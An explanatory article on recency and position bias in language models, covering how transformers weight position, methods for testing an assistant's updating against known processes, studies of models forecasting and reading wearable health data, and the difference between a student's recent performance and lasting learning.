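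*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) tested how position and endorsements affect models that choose between texts. Jev favoured the second position in all three tasks, Clef had almost no position preference, and a third model's preference changed direction from task to task. A note that readers had endorsed one of the texts moved every model towards that text in every task. In a chat, the user's opinion may influence the model more than where a reading appears.

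### Why position matters in a transformer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of these models use a type of network called a transformer, in which each token gathers information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention. Attention gives some tokens more weight than others, and two parts of the transformer's design make these weights depend on position.

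The causal mask lets a token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The opening words can therefore influence everything that follows, and this repeats in every layer of the network, while words near the end have few later tokens to influence. MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025) describes research showing that this favours the beginning of a text. Positional encoding marks where each token stands. Many versions weaken the connection between distant tokens, which favours the text closest to the reply.

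Training also contributes to recency and primacy, according to *Lost in the Middle* (2025). Recency arises from training material that mostly requires the latest information, and primacy from material that requires recall from the whole text, although the model's left-to-right design adds to primacy. Yi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Basin*, found that models give more attention to the first and last items in a series than to the middle ones. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) tested meaningless text by repeating one token among random ones and measuring how strongly models predicted each of the tokens that had followed it earlier. The predictions still depended on position, in a pattern that differed between models.

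*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* found that the bias towards the beginning of a text weakened once the text filled more than about half of the context window, while the bias towards the end remained.

These mechanisms explain why position can matter, but they don't predict which way a given judgment will move. Much of this research measures whether a model can find a fact in a text, but a model that finds every weigh-in can still rely too heavily on one of them.

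### A procedure for testing an assistant

A tester can apply these methods to invented weight histories in which one reading is unusually high.

1. **Prepare the evidence.** Date every reading. Ask for a number, such as the current underlying weight or the probability that the diet is still working, because a yes-or-no answer hides small shifts.

2. **Measure the noise.** Run the same prompt repeatedly, since a model's answers vary by chance. If ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 1 point, it takes about 175 runs in each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points. Spread the runs over many histories, because one history may be unusual.

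3. **Swap and balance the positions.** Put the high reading first, last and in several places between, equally often, and keep the other readings in the same order. Extra weight at the end compared with the middle is recency, and extra weight at the start is primacy. Both can occur at once. In one version of Ibis0, the first and last places had equally raised values, so comparing only those two would have missed the effect.

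4. **Vary the timing.** Ask once after all the readings, then in a separate run ask after each one. Add a third version in which the readings arrive one by one but the assistant's earlier replies say only that it has recorded them. If the judgment shifts in the second version and not in the third, the cause is the earlier assessments rather than the gradual arrival of the evidence.

5. **Vary the user's wishes separately.** Let the user hope in one version that the gain is only water, and fear in another that the diet has failed. Combine each version with each order. A shift that follows the user's view in every order is agreement with the user, while one that follows the position whatever the user hopes is an order effect.

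6. **Include clear and unclear cases.** *Fragile Preferences* (2025) distinguishes models that use position to break a tie from models whose preferences position actually distorts. If order matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced, it does less harm than if it overturns a clear trend.

A tester who then tries a remedy, such as a new layout for the readings, needs a control. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a sham change to the prompt reduced the order effect from 41.8 to 16.0 percentage points in one model and from 26.7 to 11.7 in another. A developer should therefore credit a new layout's design only if it reduces the order effect more than both the original prompt and a sham change do.

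Averaging the answers over all orders cancels much of the position effect and gives a steadier estimate. But each user sees only one order, so the tester should also report how much the answers differ between orders.

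## Testing a model's estimates against a known process

A model that gives all the evidence twice the weight it deserves can still pass every order test. A tester can catch this error by using a computer to generate readings from a process with chosen settings, for which a formula gives the best possible estimate. The tester then measures how far the model's estimate is from the formula's.

### Choices that follow the last round

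In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between two options 100 times. After each choice, the model saw both options' payoffs. The odds never changed, so every round was equally informative, and after 100 rounds the latest one should have made up only 1% of the weight in an estimate. The experiment had four versions with different payoffs, and 110 people played for comparison.

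Horowitz and Plonsky compared the choices with simple rules. One rule is to pick whichever option had the higher payoff in the last round. On average, it matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and the prompt format, and 67% of people's. Another rule is to pick the option with the higher average payoff so far. It matched 51% to 67% of the models' choices and 65% of people's.

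A choice can match the last-round rule by accident, so these averages need some care. In one version, option A always gave nothing, while option B gave 1 point in 90% of rounds and lost 10 points in the rest. A player who always chose B would match the rule about 90% of the time while ignoring every outcome. The evidence is clearer in the version where either A gave 6 points or B gave 9, with equal chances. There the models matched the rule in 87% to 100% of choices, and people in 58%. Following the last round also earns less, averaging 3.75 points a round compared with 4.5 for always choosing B.

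Restating the full history in every prompt did little to reduce the models' reliance on the last round. It lowered Gemini's average match with the last-round rule from 91% to 84%, but raised GPT-4o mini's from 78% to 82%. In the ordinary chat format, GPT-4o mini more often followed another rule that also uses only the last round, which is to keep an option if it was rewarded and switch if it wasn't. That rule matched 88% of its choices.

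Both models date from 2024, and Horowitz and Plonsky call for new tests as models improve. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports much better results for GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards that bring immediate rewards and occasional penalties. The models came close to the best possible play and learned faster than people. The two experiments used different games, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from better models. Choices are also only indirect evidence about estimates, since a model could estimate both options' averages correctly and still pick the one that did better recently.

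### Judging a coin after every flip

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, measured estimates more directly. They showed seven open models 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, one flip per message, and asked for a prediction of the next flip. The models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model behaves. Samanta and colleagues took the probability that a model gave to "heads" as its estimate and compared it with the best one:

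best estimate = (1 + heads) / (2 + flips)

The formula assumes that every bias was equally likely at the start. It gives an estimate of 4/6, or 0.67, after three heads in four flips, and 76/102, or 0.75, after 75 heads in 100 flips. The gain is 1/3 for the first flip, which means the estimate moves a third of the way towards the result, and 1/102 for the hundredth.

All the models' estimates tended to move in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and the larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1 when the coin was biased.

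The larger models overreacted to the record, but this isn't necessarily recency bias. Each question restated the total number of heads and tails, so a model could ignore the order of the flips and still give heads a probability of 0.95 based on totals of 75 heads and 25 tails. To show recency bias, a study would have to compare records with the same totals but different endings. The wording of the question may also explain part of the result. The models had to answer with a single letter, A or B, and heads is the better guess whether its probability is 0.75 or 0.95. A model that puts nearly all its probability on the better guess will look overconfident even if it could have estimated the coin's bias well.

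How the flips were grouped into messages also affected the error, mainly for the smaller models. The average error of Qwen 2.5 3B was 26 percentage points with one flip per message, 15 with ten and 18 with all 100 in one message. A tester should therefore deliver the readings the way the real assistant receives them.

A second task shows that a better estimate doesn't guarantee a better forecast. The models read a user's film ratings, judged which of four types the user belonged to, and predicted the user's rating of another film. Errors were scored from 0, a perfect match with the best answer, to 100, the worst. The error in judging the type fell from 61 in the smallest Llama model to 45 in the largest, but the error in predicting the rating rose from 28 to 53. A tester should therefore ask an assistant both to estimate someone's current weight and to predict how it will change.

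More direct evidence of recency comes from small models. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) gave Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 2 to 8 billion parameters a series of die rolls or random numbers and examined their predictions after each one. A formula that gives old evidence less weight with every new observation described the predictions better than one that weights all evidence equally. Old evidence lost weight faster in versions trained to follow instructions. However, the process generating the numbers changed abruptly halfway through, so some discounting of old evidence was correct.

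### Forecasting a series that returns to its average

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, tested the open model Qwen3-32B on series with a known ρ, the share of a deviation from the average that is expected to remain one period later. They used six values of ρ from 0 to 1. The model forecast the next two values from the latest 40, then received the next value and forecast again.

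This design produces two forecasts of the same value, one made two periods ahead and one made a period later, when one more value is known. The difference between them is the revision. Gao and colleagues then fitted this equation:

actual value − latest forecast = a + b × revision

For a good forecaster, b is zero. If actual values regularly fell below the forecast after upward revisions, the forecaster could do better by revising less, so a negative b is a sign of overreaction. At ρ = 0, Qwen3-32B had a b of −0.456, meaning each extra 10 points of upward revision left the forecast about 4.6 points further above the actual value.

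| ρ | Original model | Told to be a rational investor | Warned about the bias | After fine-tuning | Repeating the last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.472 | −0.438 | −0.073 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.460 | −0.344 | −0.059 | −0.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.391 | −0.286 | −0.068 | −0.3 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.382 | −0.224 | −0.045 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.311 | −0.155 | −0.003 | −0.1 |
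| 1 | −0.260 | −0.255 | −0.150 | −0.027 | 0 |

For comparison, the last column gives the calculated b, −(1 − ρ)/2, of a forecaster who always expects the latest value to continue. The model resembles this forecaster at ρ = 0. The right forecast there is constant, but the model's forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9, almost as large as the series' standard deviation of 20. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it asked for the change from the last value rather than for the next value.

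At ρ = 1, repeating the last value is the correct forecast, but the model still had a b of −0.260. It may have projected the latest movement forward. Random errors in its forecasts could also make b negative, because an error that raises a forecast increases the revision and also puts the forecast further above the actual value. The coefficient b shows that the forecasts are flawed, but it doesn't measure how much weight the model gave the last value.

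Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, ran a similar experiment on models from 2023 and 2024, which were given the series as charts. The ρ implied by one-period-ahead forecasts was close to the true value for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but too high for smaller models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. When forecasting five periods ahead, even the larger models overestimated how long deviations would last. If ρ is 0.6, only about 8% of a deviation should remain by then. An assistant that makes good short-term forecasts may therefore still be wrong about where someone will be in several months.

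### Stock returns

Gao and colleagues also asked Qwen3-32B to forecast next month's return for companies in the S&P 500 index, given each company's returns over the past 12 months. The prompt left out names and dates so that the model couldn't recall what had happened. They then fitted an equation relating each forecast to the 12 past returns, allowing for differences between companies and between months.

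The latest month had the largest coefficient, at 0.394, followed by 0.111 for the month before and 0.035 for the one before that. If a stock's latest return was 10 percentage points higher, the model's forecast was about 3.9 points higher. In the actual returns from 2016 to 2024, the same coefficient was −0.048, so the next return was about half a point lower, though this small reversal could be chance. The best weight for the latest month was close to zero. Stocks with higher forecasts tended to earn slightly less, so the model's forecasts were slightly misleading for comparing stocks.

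### Why warnings failed and fine-tuning worked

Instructions did not remove the bias in either experiment. Telling the model it was a sophisticated rational investor left b almost unchanged and raised the coefficient on the latest stock return to 0.430. A paragraph describing the bias and telling the model to avoid it worked better, lowering that coefficient to 0.234. It also roughly halved b for the series with the highest ρ, but had almost no effect on b at ρ = 0, where the bias was worst. A general warning doesn't specify how much weight the model should give the latest value.

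Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, supplies that information. Gao and colleagues generated 128 new series for each ρ and paired each history with the correct forecast, which gave about 30,000 examples. They kept the original model's parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, usually less than 1% of the total. The training cost a few hundred dollars. On series the model hadn't seen, b ranged from −0.073 to −0.003, and none of the six values differed clearly from zero.

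Nobody knows the correct forecast for a stock, so the researchers fine-tuned the model on the returns that actually followed, using data from 2001 to 2011. In the test years, the coefficient on the latest month's return changed from 0.394 to −0.120, and stocks with higher forecasts now tended to earn slightly more. The new forecasts correctly reflected a reversal, but one two and a half times as strong as the reversal in the data. They were also much too optimistic on average, at 2.9% a month, while the original model's average forecast had matched the actual 1.1%.

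A developer could use the same method for body weight or quiz results by generating histories and calculating the best estimate for each. The examples should include processes that need a high gain as well as slow ones, since a model trained only on slow processes might learn to ignore new readings in every case. The developer should also test the trained model in real conversations. Gao and colleagues tested their model on the same kinds of prompt it had trained on, so it is unclear whether the correction would carry over to a worried user's message about a weigh-in.

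### Measuring the gain directly

A team can measure how much weight a model gives to the latest reading by changing that reading and nothing else:

implied gain = change in the model's estimate / change in the last reading

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The daily weigher from the earlier example has noise of 0.8 kg, true daily steps of 0.1 kg and a correct gain of 0.12. The tester generates 28 weighings, states the size of the noise and the steps in the prompt, and asks the model for the weigher's underlying weight today to two decimal places. The last weighing is 86.0 kg in one version and 87.6 kg in the other. Suppose the model's average answers are 86.10 kg and 86.90 kg. A 1.6 kg difference in the last weighing has raised the estimate by 0.80 kg, so the implied gain is 0.50, about four times the correct one. That gain would be correct for someone whose true weight typically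 moved by 0.57 kg a day.

Several details affect the result:

- **Repetition.** If the model's answers vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.2 kg, 20 runs of each version give the implied gain with a standard error of about 0.04. That is enough to tell 0.50 from 0.12.
- **Missing information.** If the prompt doesn't state the noise and the steps, the tester should compare the model with a statistical program that estimates them from the same 28 weighings.
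- **Direction and size.** A fall of 1.6 kg should give the same gain as a rise. If it doesn't, the model may be reacting to good or bad news. Very large changes are unsuitable, because a model may rightly suspect a typing error.
- **Older readings.** Changing the weighing from a week earlier by 1.6 kg should move the estimate by about 0.08 kg. A model that gives too much weight to the last reading and too little to that one has a recency bias.
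- **Accuracy.** A model that always puts the weight 0.3 kg too high can still have a perfect implied gain, because the error cancels when the tester subtracts one answer from the other. The tester has to check the estimates themselves separately.

The tester should repeat the test on a process that calls for a high gain. With noise of 0.2 kg and steps of 0.3 kg, the right gain is 0.75. A model with an implied gain of 0.50 on both series would react too much to new readings in the first series and too little in the second.

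Older models did behave roughly this way. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, had models forecast demand for a product, estimated the models' gains from the forecasts, and compared the models with people who had done the same task. The task had a stable version, in which all the variation in demand was noise, and an unstable one, in which most of it was lasting change.

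| Forecaster | Gain, stable demand | Gain, unstable demand |
|---|---|---|
| Right gain | 0 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Llama 70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |

Every model reacted too much to stable demand and too little to unstable demand. GPT-4 raised its gain by 0.17 from stable to unstable demand, when it should have raised it by 0.94. A tester who used only the stable series would have concluded that GPT-4 needed to react less. These models answered without a separate reasoning mode, so the results may not apply to models that reason first.

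### Results on the models of 2026

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, ran a closely related test on current models. They gave each model the results of 64 coin flips, added 16 new flips, and used the change in its estimate to calculate how many flips' worth of weight it gave the old ones. The right answer is 64, which leaves the new flips with 16/80, or 20%, of the weight. A lower number means that the model gave the new flips too much weight. The researchers presented the old flips either as a list of all 64 results or as totals. The ranges in the table cover two ways of asking for the estimate and, in the last row, differences between models.

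| Model | Worth of 64 flips, full list | Worth of 64 flips, summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 66 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 58–59 | 59–64 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 67–72 | 39–49 |
| Nine open models | 20–53 | 9–151 |

With a full list of flips, all three proprietary models come close to the right weight. When the old flips come as a summary, GPT-6 Sol gives the new ones too much weight, 25% to 29% instead of 20%. The open models do worse. With a full list, all of them give the new flips too much weight, up to 44%. With a summary, some give them far too much and others too little. Size doesn't help, since the largest open model, with 397 billion parameters, is no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion.

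Written reasoning largely corrected the error. When three of the open models reasoned before answering, they counted the old flips, added the new ones and calculated the answer from the total. The old evidence was then worth 58 to 67 flips in either form. Reasoning may also help explain the result for Claude Opus 5.5, since Li and colleagues couldn't switch it off for that model. Filbry (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar pattern across a wider range of problems. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when updating their beliefs, but did far better when they could reason and run code.

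Coin flips are easy to count, however, and the coin never changes. In less tidy tasks, models still overreact or underreact to new data. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tracked the beliefs of reasoning models as they searched for the best candidate in biochemical data. A rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict how its own beliefs will move, but the models' beliefs moved predictably, in the pattern that indicates overreaction. The same pattern appeared in the candidates they chose, so exaggerated language in their reasoning wasn't the cause. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (2026) found the opposite error in an older model, Llama 3.1 70B. In repeated games, it changed its beliefs by about the right amount at first but by too little as the game went on.

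These results suggest that an assistant that tracks someone's weight should calculate the estimate, preferably with code, before it comments on the latest reading. The calculation still needs checking, because when a model in Li and colleagues' experiment miscounted the old flips in its reasoning, it carried the wrong number into its answer.

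## Reading months of health data

Health records are harder to read than a series of coin flips. They mix exact measurements with rough estimates, come from devices that people replace every few years, and can contain millions of readings. Recency bias is one of several ways an assistant can misread such a record.

### A decade of Apple Watch data

In January 2026 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, gave ChatGPT ten years of his Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran his column, under the title *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*. ChatGPT advised him to talk to his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate and praised his sleep and activity. He then asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and ChatGPT gave him an F.

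Fowler's doctor disagreed with the grade. Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove it wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, called the analysis baseless.

When Fowler questioned the F, ChatGPT described it as a blunt readout from device data alone and suggested that he connect his medical records. With the records, the grade rose to a D. When he later asked for a grade many more times, the answers varied between F and B. In some conversations ChatGPT lost track of his age, his gender and some recent vital signs, or left out blood tests it had access to. Anthropic's Claude gave him a C at first, and grades between C and B− when he repeated the question.

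OpenAI told Fowler that it couldn't reproduce the wild swings, but that ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently between conversations. Anthropic said that chatbots' answers naturally vary. Both companies say their health products are not meant for clinical assessment. Only a group of beta users had the feature at the time, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Apple Health Integration Flaws Exposed in New Report*, so the grades are weak evidence about the product OpenAI offers now.

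### Why none of these errors is clearly recency bias

Fowler asked ChatGPT to chart his heart rate over the decade and saw big swings in his resting heart rate whenever he got a new watch. The watches most likely measured differently, and Apple says it keeps improving these measurements. ChatGPT treated the swings as changes in his health. This error is neglect of instrument change, and choosing the right gain doesn't prevent it. If a new watch always reads 3 beats a minute higher than the old one, the filter that suits the daily weigher would include most of the false rise in its estimate within three weeks, because it can't distinguish a lasting measurement error from a lasting change in heart rate.

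*ComBodied Agents* (2026) lists firmware, the manufacturer's data processing and device position among the factors that affect wearable readings. A software update could therefore shift someone's numbers overnight, and it may be harder to notice than a new watch. An assistant needs to know which device, and ideally which software version, produced each reading.

ChatGPT also relied too heavily on a poor measure. It had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but it based much of its verdict on VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. Measuring this properly requires a treadmill and a mask, and the watch only estimates it. Independent researchers have found the estimates too low by 13% on average, which would turn a true value of 40 into about 35. Averaging ten years of readings doesn't remove an error that is always in the same direction. ChatGPT also relied on heart-rate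 variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which Topol considers too imprecise to be the main basis for a judgment.

The grades were also unstable, swinging between F and B. Recency bias would instead push repeated answers to the same question about the same record in the same direction. The missing age and gender suggest a gap in what the model received or used. That gap alone could change a grade, since normal fitness values depend on both.

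Fowler's test can't rule out recency bias either. He never changed the latest readings to see what would happen, and he doesn't say whether the increase ChatGPT flagged coincided with a new watch.

### Inferring how someone feels

The benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, cover many more people. *BALMS* (Wu, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could infer people's mood, stress or anxiety from phone and wearable data. The models received the previous 7 or 14 days of data and predicted the score the person had reported. The study used five models, from small open ones to Claude Haiku 4.5, in four set-ups. One put the data straight into the prompt, two retrieved selected parts of the history, and one let the model write and run code. Each model ran in each set-up with and without written reasoning, which gave 40 results for each kind of score.

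None of the systems was trained on the task. For comparison, Wu and colleagues calculated the error of a predictor that uses no sensor data and always gives the average score from the training data.

| Score | Average error, always predicting the mean | Average error, best system | Results better than the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily mood | 0.58 | 0.41 | 9 of 40 |
| Daily stress | 0.48 | 0.45 | 3 of 40 |
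| Weekly anxiety | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0 of 40 |

Only 12 of the 120 results beat the mean, a rule that ignores recent data. This may reflect overreaction to that data, but the mean also had an advantage because it came from people's actual scores, and the models had no such examples. A model that recognized every change in stress correctly would still do worse than the mean if it placed everyone a full point too high. To separate this error from overreaction, a tester would have to compare changes in the predictions with changes in each person's scores.

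With Qwen2.5-14B, adding more days to the prompt made the predictions worse. A longer history helped only when the system retrieved the days most similar to the one in question, whatever their date. It then cut the error by about 29% for stress and 9% for anxiety.

### Reading the data and interpreting it

A model can misjudge someone's health by misreading the numbers or by misunderstanding what they mean. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for these two errors separately, using 4,084 questions about 200 real people, with up to 500 days of measurements per person. About two thirds are data questions, which ask for something the model can calculate, such as a trend or the time a signal took to recover. The others ask what the data imply about the person's health. Each question has ten possible answers, so random guessing would get about 10% right.

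| Model | Data questions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with Python | 72.9% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 53.5% |

Thirteen of the 14 models did better on the health questions than on the data questions. An assistant can therefore give a sensible-sounding interpretation of numbers it has misread. Letting GPT-5.4 run Python code raised its overall score from 51.2% to 71.3%, and its score on data questions rose above its score on health questions. Giving it summary statistics such as minimum and maximum values hardly helped, and replacing the numbers with charts made its score much worse.

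Models also relied on general knowledge when they should have used the person's own record. GPT-5.4 correctly judged how strongly two signals were linked 63% of the time for obvious pairs, such as steps and energy burned. For pairs such as resting heart rate and stress, where the answer had to come from the data, it was right 15% of the time, although the links were equally strong. This error differs from both recency and primacy bias because the model gives too little weight to the whole record.

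Claude Opus 4.6 evidently uses old readings when a question calls for them, which counts against an extreme form of recency bias. When Lee and colleagues removed the older history, the model's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 39.8% on questions that depend on a long-run baseline and stayed the same on questions about a recent period. This result doesn't show whether the model would use the old readings unprompted when a worried user mentions one bad night.

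*LifeAgentBench* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 22,573 questions about the diet, sleep, activity and emotions of 100 people who had kept records for about a month. The best of 13 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered 58.9% correctly with the records in its prompt. Questions about statistics over long periods were especially hard. In a detailed comparison, models averaged 5.7% on these questions when they read the records directly and 15.3% when they wrote database queries.

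Models often had more trouble finding the data than using it. On average, only 29% of the queries that ran returned all the data the model needed. When it had all the data, GPT-4o answered correctly 96% of the time. Tian and colleagues also built an agent that splits a question into steps and uses tools to fetch records and calculate. With a small Qwen model, the agent raised average accuracy on the hardest questions from under 10% to 40%.

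The researchers cleaned up missing and anomalous values before writing the questions, so LifeAgentBench leaves out the single strange readings that could lead an assistant to overreact.

### Calculating before the model sees the data

If models misread numbers, a developer can have ordinary code analyze the data instead. In *AskWearables*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) describe a program they built to sit between an assistant and a person's wearable data. The assistant sends the program a question in plain language. A second language model, which never sees the data, turns the question into a formal query, and tested code calculates the answer. The assistant then receives a short summary, for example that heart-rate variability was steady over 28 nights, with warnings about missing days or a change of device.

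The code defines what is usual for a person as the median of the last 28 valid days from the same device. It needs at least 14 such days and starts again when the device changes. This rule would have kept differences between Fowler's watches from being mistaken for changes in his heart, but it leaves him without a baseline for two weeks after each new watch. A 28-day baseline also shifts as the person changes, so a decline spread over a year could look normal every month. An assistant that tracks slow processes needs a longer comparison as well.

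Kodathala and colleagues tested the program on ten simulated people with 45 days of data each. Nine of the records contained a complication, such as a new watch, a flight across time zones or days without data. Nine models answered 100 questions, averaging 83% accuracy with the raw data in the prompt and 97% with the program. Most of the gain went to weaker models. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 63% to 98%, while GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 96% to 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 from 98% to 100%.

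The largest difference was on a question about the four-week trend in heart-rate variability. Models answered correctly in 44% of runs with the raw data and in all runs with the program. Eight of the ten people had no trend, so the models with raw data must have failed in at least 45% of the runs about those eight. Some of the failed runs may have ended without an answer, but in one case Llama 3.3 compared weekly averages and reported a decline where there was none. This was an overreaction to noise, though not necessarily to the latest reading.

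The test favoured the program on the trend question. The program reports a trend only if the slope is at least 2.5 times its standard error, and the answer key counted everyone without a built-in trend as flat. Leaving out this question and the runs in which the model used up its output limit halves the overall gain from 14 to 7 percentage points. Some of the remaining gain may come from the second language model, which was larger than several of the assistants it helped.

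On an older set of questions about simulated wearable data, the program made the models less accurate. Their average on answerable questions fell from 56% to 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fell from 65% to 45%, mainly because the program left out information the assistant needed. For a question about how many days someone had slept too little, for instance, the program returned only a yes or no. After two revisions, it matched raw data on new questions of the same kind, at 55% for six open models. A developer who computes summaries in advance has to anticipate what users will ask, and should let the assistant request more detail.

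A correct summary also doesn't guarantee a correct reply. In one run, the program sent Llama 3.3 a step count for the week with a warning that three days were missing and the true total was unknown. Llama's reply gave the partial count as the total.

### What users say about Google's coach

Google replaced its Fitbit app with Google Health in 2026 and added a coach based on its Gemini models. In June, Blake (2026) reported in *‘The coach suggested I ditch my dog’* that some users called the coach's fitness advice "unhinged". In August, TechRadar's *‘All of these states are made up’* described complaints about invented information. TechRadar's *It 'inanely comments on things you've already done'*, whose headline quotes another user's complaint, covered an update that lets people hide the coach.

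Stinson (2026), in *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike*, quotes a user who finds the coach's messages obvious, outdated or useless, and cites a review in which the coach contradicted its own observations. Google released an update in October that addressed problems with the coach's memory, among other things. Boxall (2026), in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, argues that the app's newer health-monitoring features can do more harm than good and that it is unclear how well they work.

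These reports show what annoys some users, but not how often it happens, since satisfied users have less reason to post. None of the complaints is about overreaction to a single day. Some are about the opposite problem, out-of-date advice that relies on old information for too long. Bhatia (2026), in *I've used Google Health for 2 months*, writes that the app has improved a lot but that its AI still "remembers too much".

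### Favourable evidence

Fowler himself liked using ChatGPT to plot his data and to answer narrow questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children. In *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026), a user study of AI guidance based on wearable data, one participant reported doing the suggested light exercises every day. Another was shocked by how wrong they had been about their own heart rate. These comments show that people can find the guidance useful, but without a comparison group they don't show that it improved anyone's health.

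A stricter test is to have experts judge the advice. In *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026), clinicians and lifestyle coaches reviewed AI coaching plans blind. Reviewers need to see the preceding months of data to recognize a plan that overreacts to one bad week. The study left to future work whether users keep to the plans and become healthier. Its forecasts of the effects of changing a habit also come from observational data, in which people who sleep more, for example, may differ from others in many ways.

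### What a direct test would need

To detect recency bias in health advice, a tester has to change the newest reading, keep everything else the same and know roughly how much the advice should change. Fowler's experiment and the benchmarks were not designed for this kind of test.

Experiments show that the order of medical evidence affects models' diagnoses. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), reversing the order of the same clinical facts lowered diagnostic performance by 26 percentage points over 100 cases. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) found that reordering evidence changed 29% to 53% of final outcomes, depending on the model, partly because models could diagnose before they had seen everything. Among cases that reached the same point with the same evidence, reordering still changed 6% to 21% of outcomes for most models. The correct diagnosis in each case is fixed, so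 these results don't show how a model follows a state that changes.

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave models the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients at up to four points in the first 24 hours and asked how likely the patient was to need a ventilator within a day. In separate experiments on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, they varied the new evidence and the earlier estimate the model was told it had made.

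With the current evidence fixed, raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 percentage points. The current evidence covered the previous 24 hours, which was the whole stay up to that point, so the earlier estimate should have added nothing. This is the opposite of recency bias, since an old judgment keeps influencing new ones. Telling the model that its earlier assessment might be wrong or outdated weakened this influence but made the estimates slightly less accurate.

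With the earlier estimate held constant, much worse breathing measurements raised the risk estimate by 45 points on average, while equally large improvements lowered it by 26. Part of the gap arises because a low estimate has little room to fall, but for moderate and strong evidence a difference remained after Zeng and Zhang corrected for this. That difference could still be partly justified, because a deterioration may be more informative about a patient's risk than an improvement of the same size. Repeating old evidence hardly changed the estimate. Overall, the model was barely better than chance at predicting which patients would need a ventilator.

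The experiment covers hours in intensive care, where a patient's true state can change quickly. No published study appears to have run an equivalent experiment on months of everyday health data. Such a test could use invented records of resting heart rate, sleep and weight with four endings: an ordinary day, one bad day, one bad day on which the user reports having flu, and two bad weeks. A good assistant would keep its training plan after the single bad day, suggest rest for the flu, and reconsider the plan after two bad weeks. A fifth ending, in which a new watch gives higher readings from its first day, would distinguish recency bias from a failure to account for the change of device.

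The precautions for tests with invented weight histories apply here too, and Fowler's changing grades show why repeated runs matter most. If grades for the same record vary with a standard deviation of one letter, a test needs about 63 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-letter drop caused by one bad day.

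## Judging what a student has learned from recent answers

A student's recent answers can overstate what the student has learned, an error with no close parallel in measurements of body weight. Practice improves answers given during and just after it, but part of that improvement soon fades. An assistant mostly sees answers from this period because students tend to ask for help while they are working on a topic rather than weeks later.

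### Practice scores and lasting knowledge

Psychologists distinguish learning from performance. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define learning as a relatively permanent change that lets people remember and use knowledge later. Performance is what a teacher can observe during or right after practice. Their review covers decades of experiments, including some in which one improved while the other got worse.

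In one of these, by Rohrer and Taylor, people learned to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid. One group finished all the problems on one solid before starting the next, while the other worked through the four kinds in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the second did better on a test a week later. Shea and Morgan found much the same with arm movements. People who practised one movement at a time were faster during practice, but those who practised three in random order were faster overall ten days later.

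Sometimes an immediate test misses a difference that appears later. In a study of French vocabulary, some high school students studied for 30 minutes on one day and others for 10 minutes on each of three days. The groups scored almost the same right after their last session, but a week later the students who had studied over three days remembered more.

An assistant that compared the two mathematics groups by their latest answers would recommend the worse way to practise. It would do the same if it weighted every answer from the session equally, so giving recent answers less weight doesn't solve the problem. According to Soderstrom and Bjork, learners themselves often take good performance as proof of learning, and may therefore prefer less effective ways to study.

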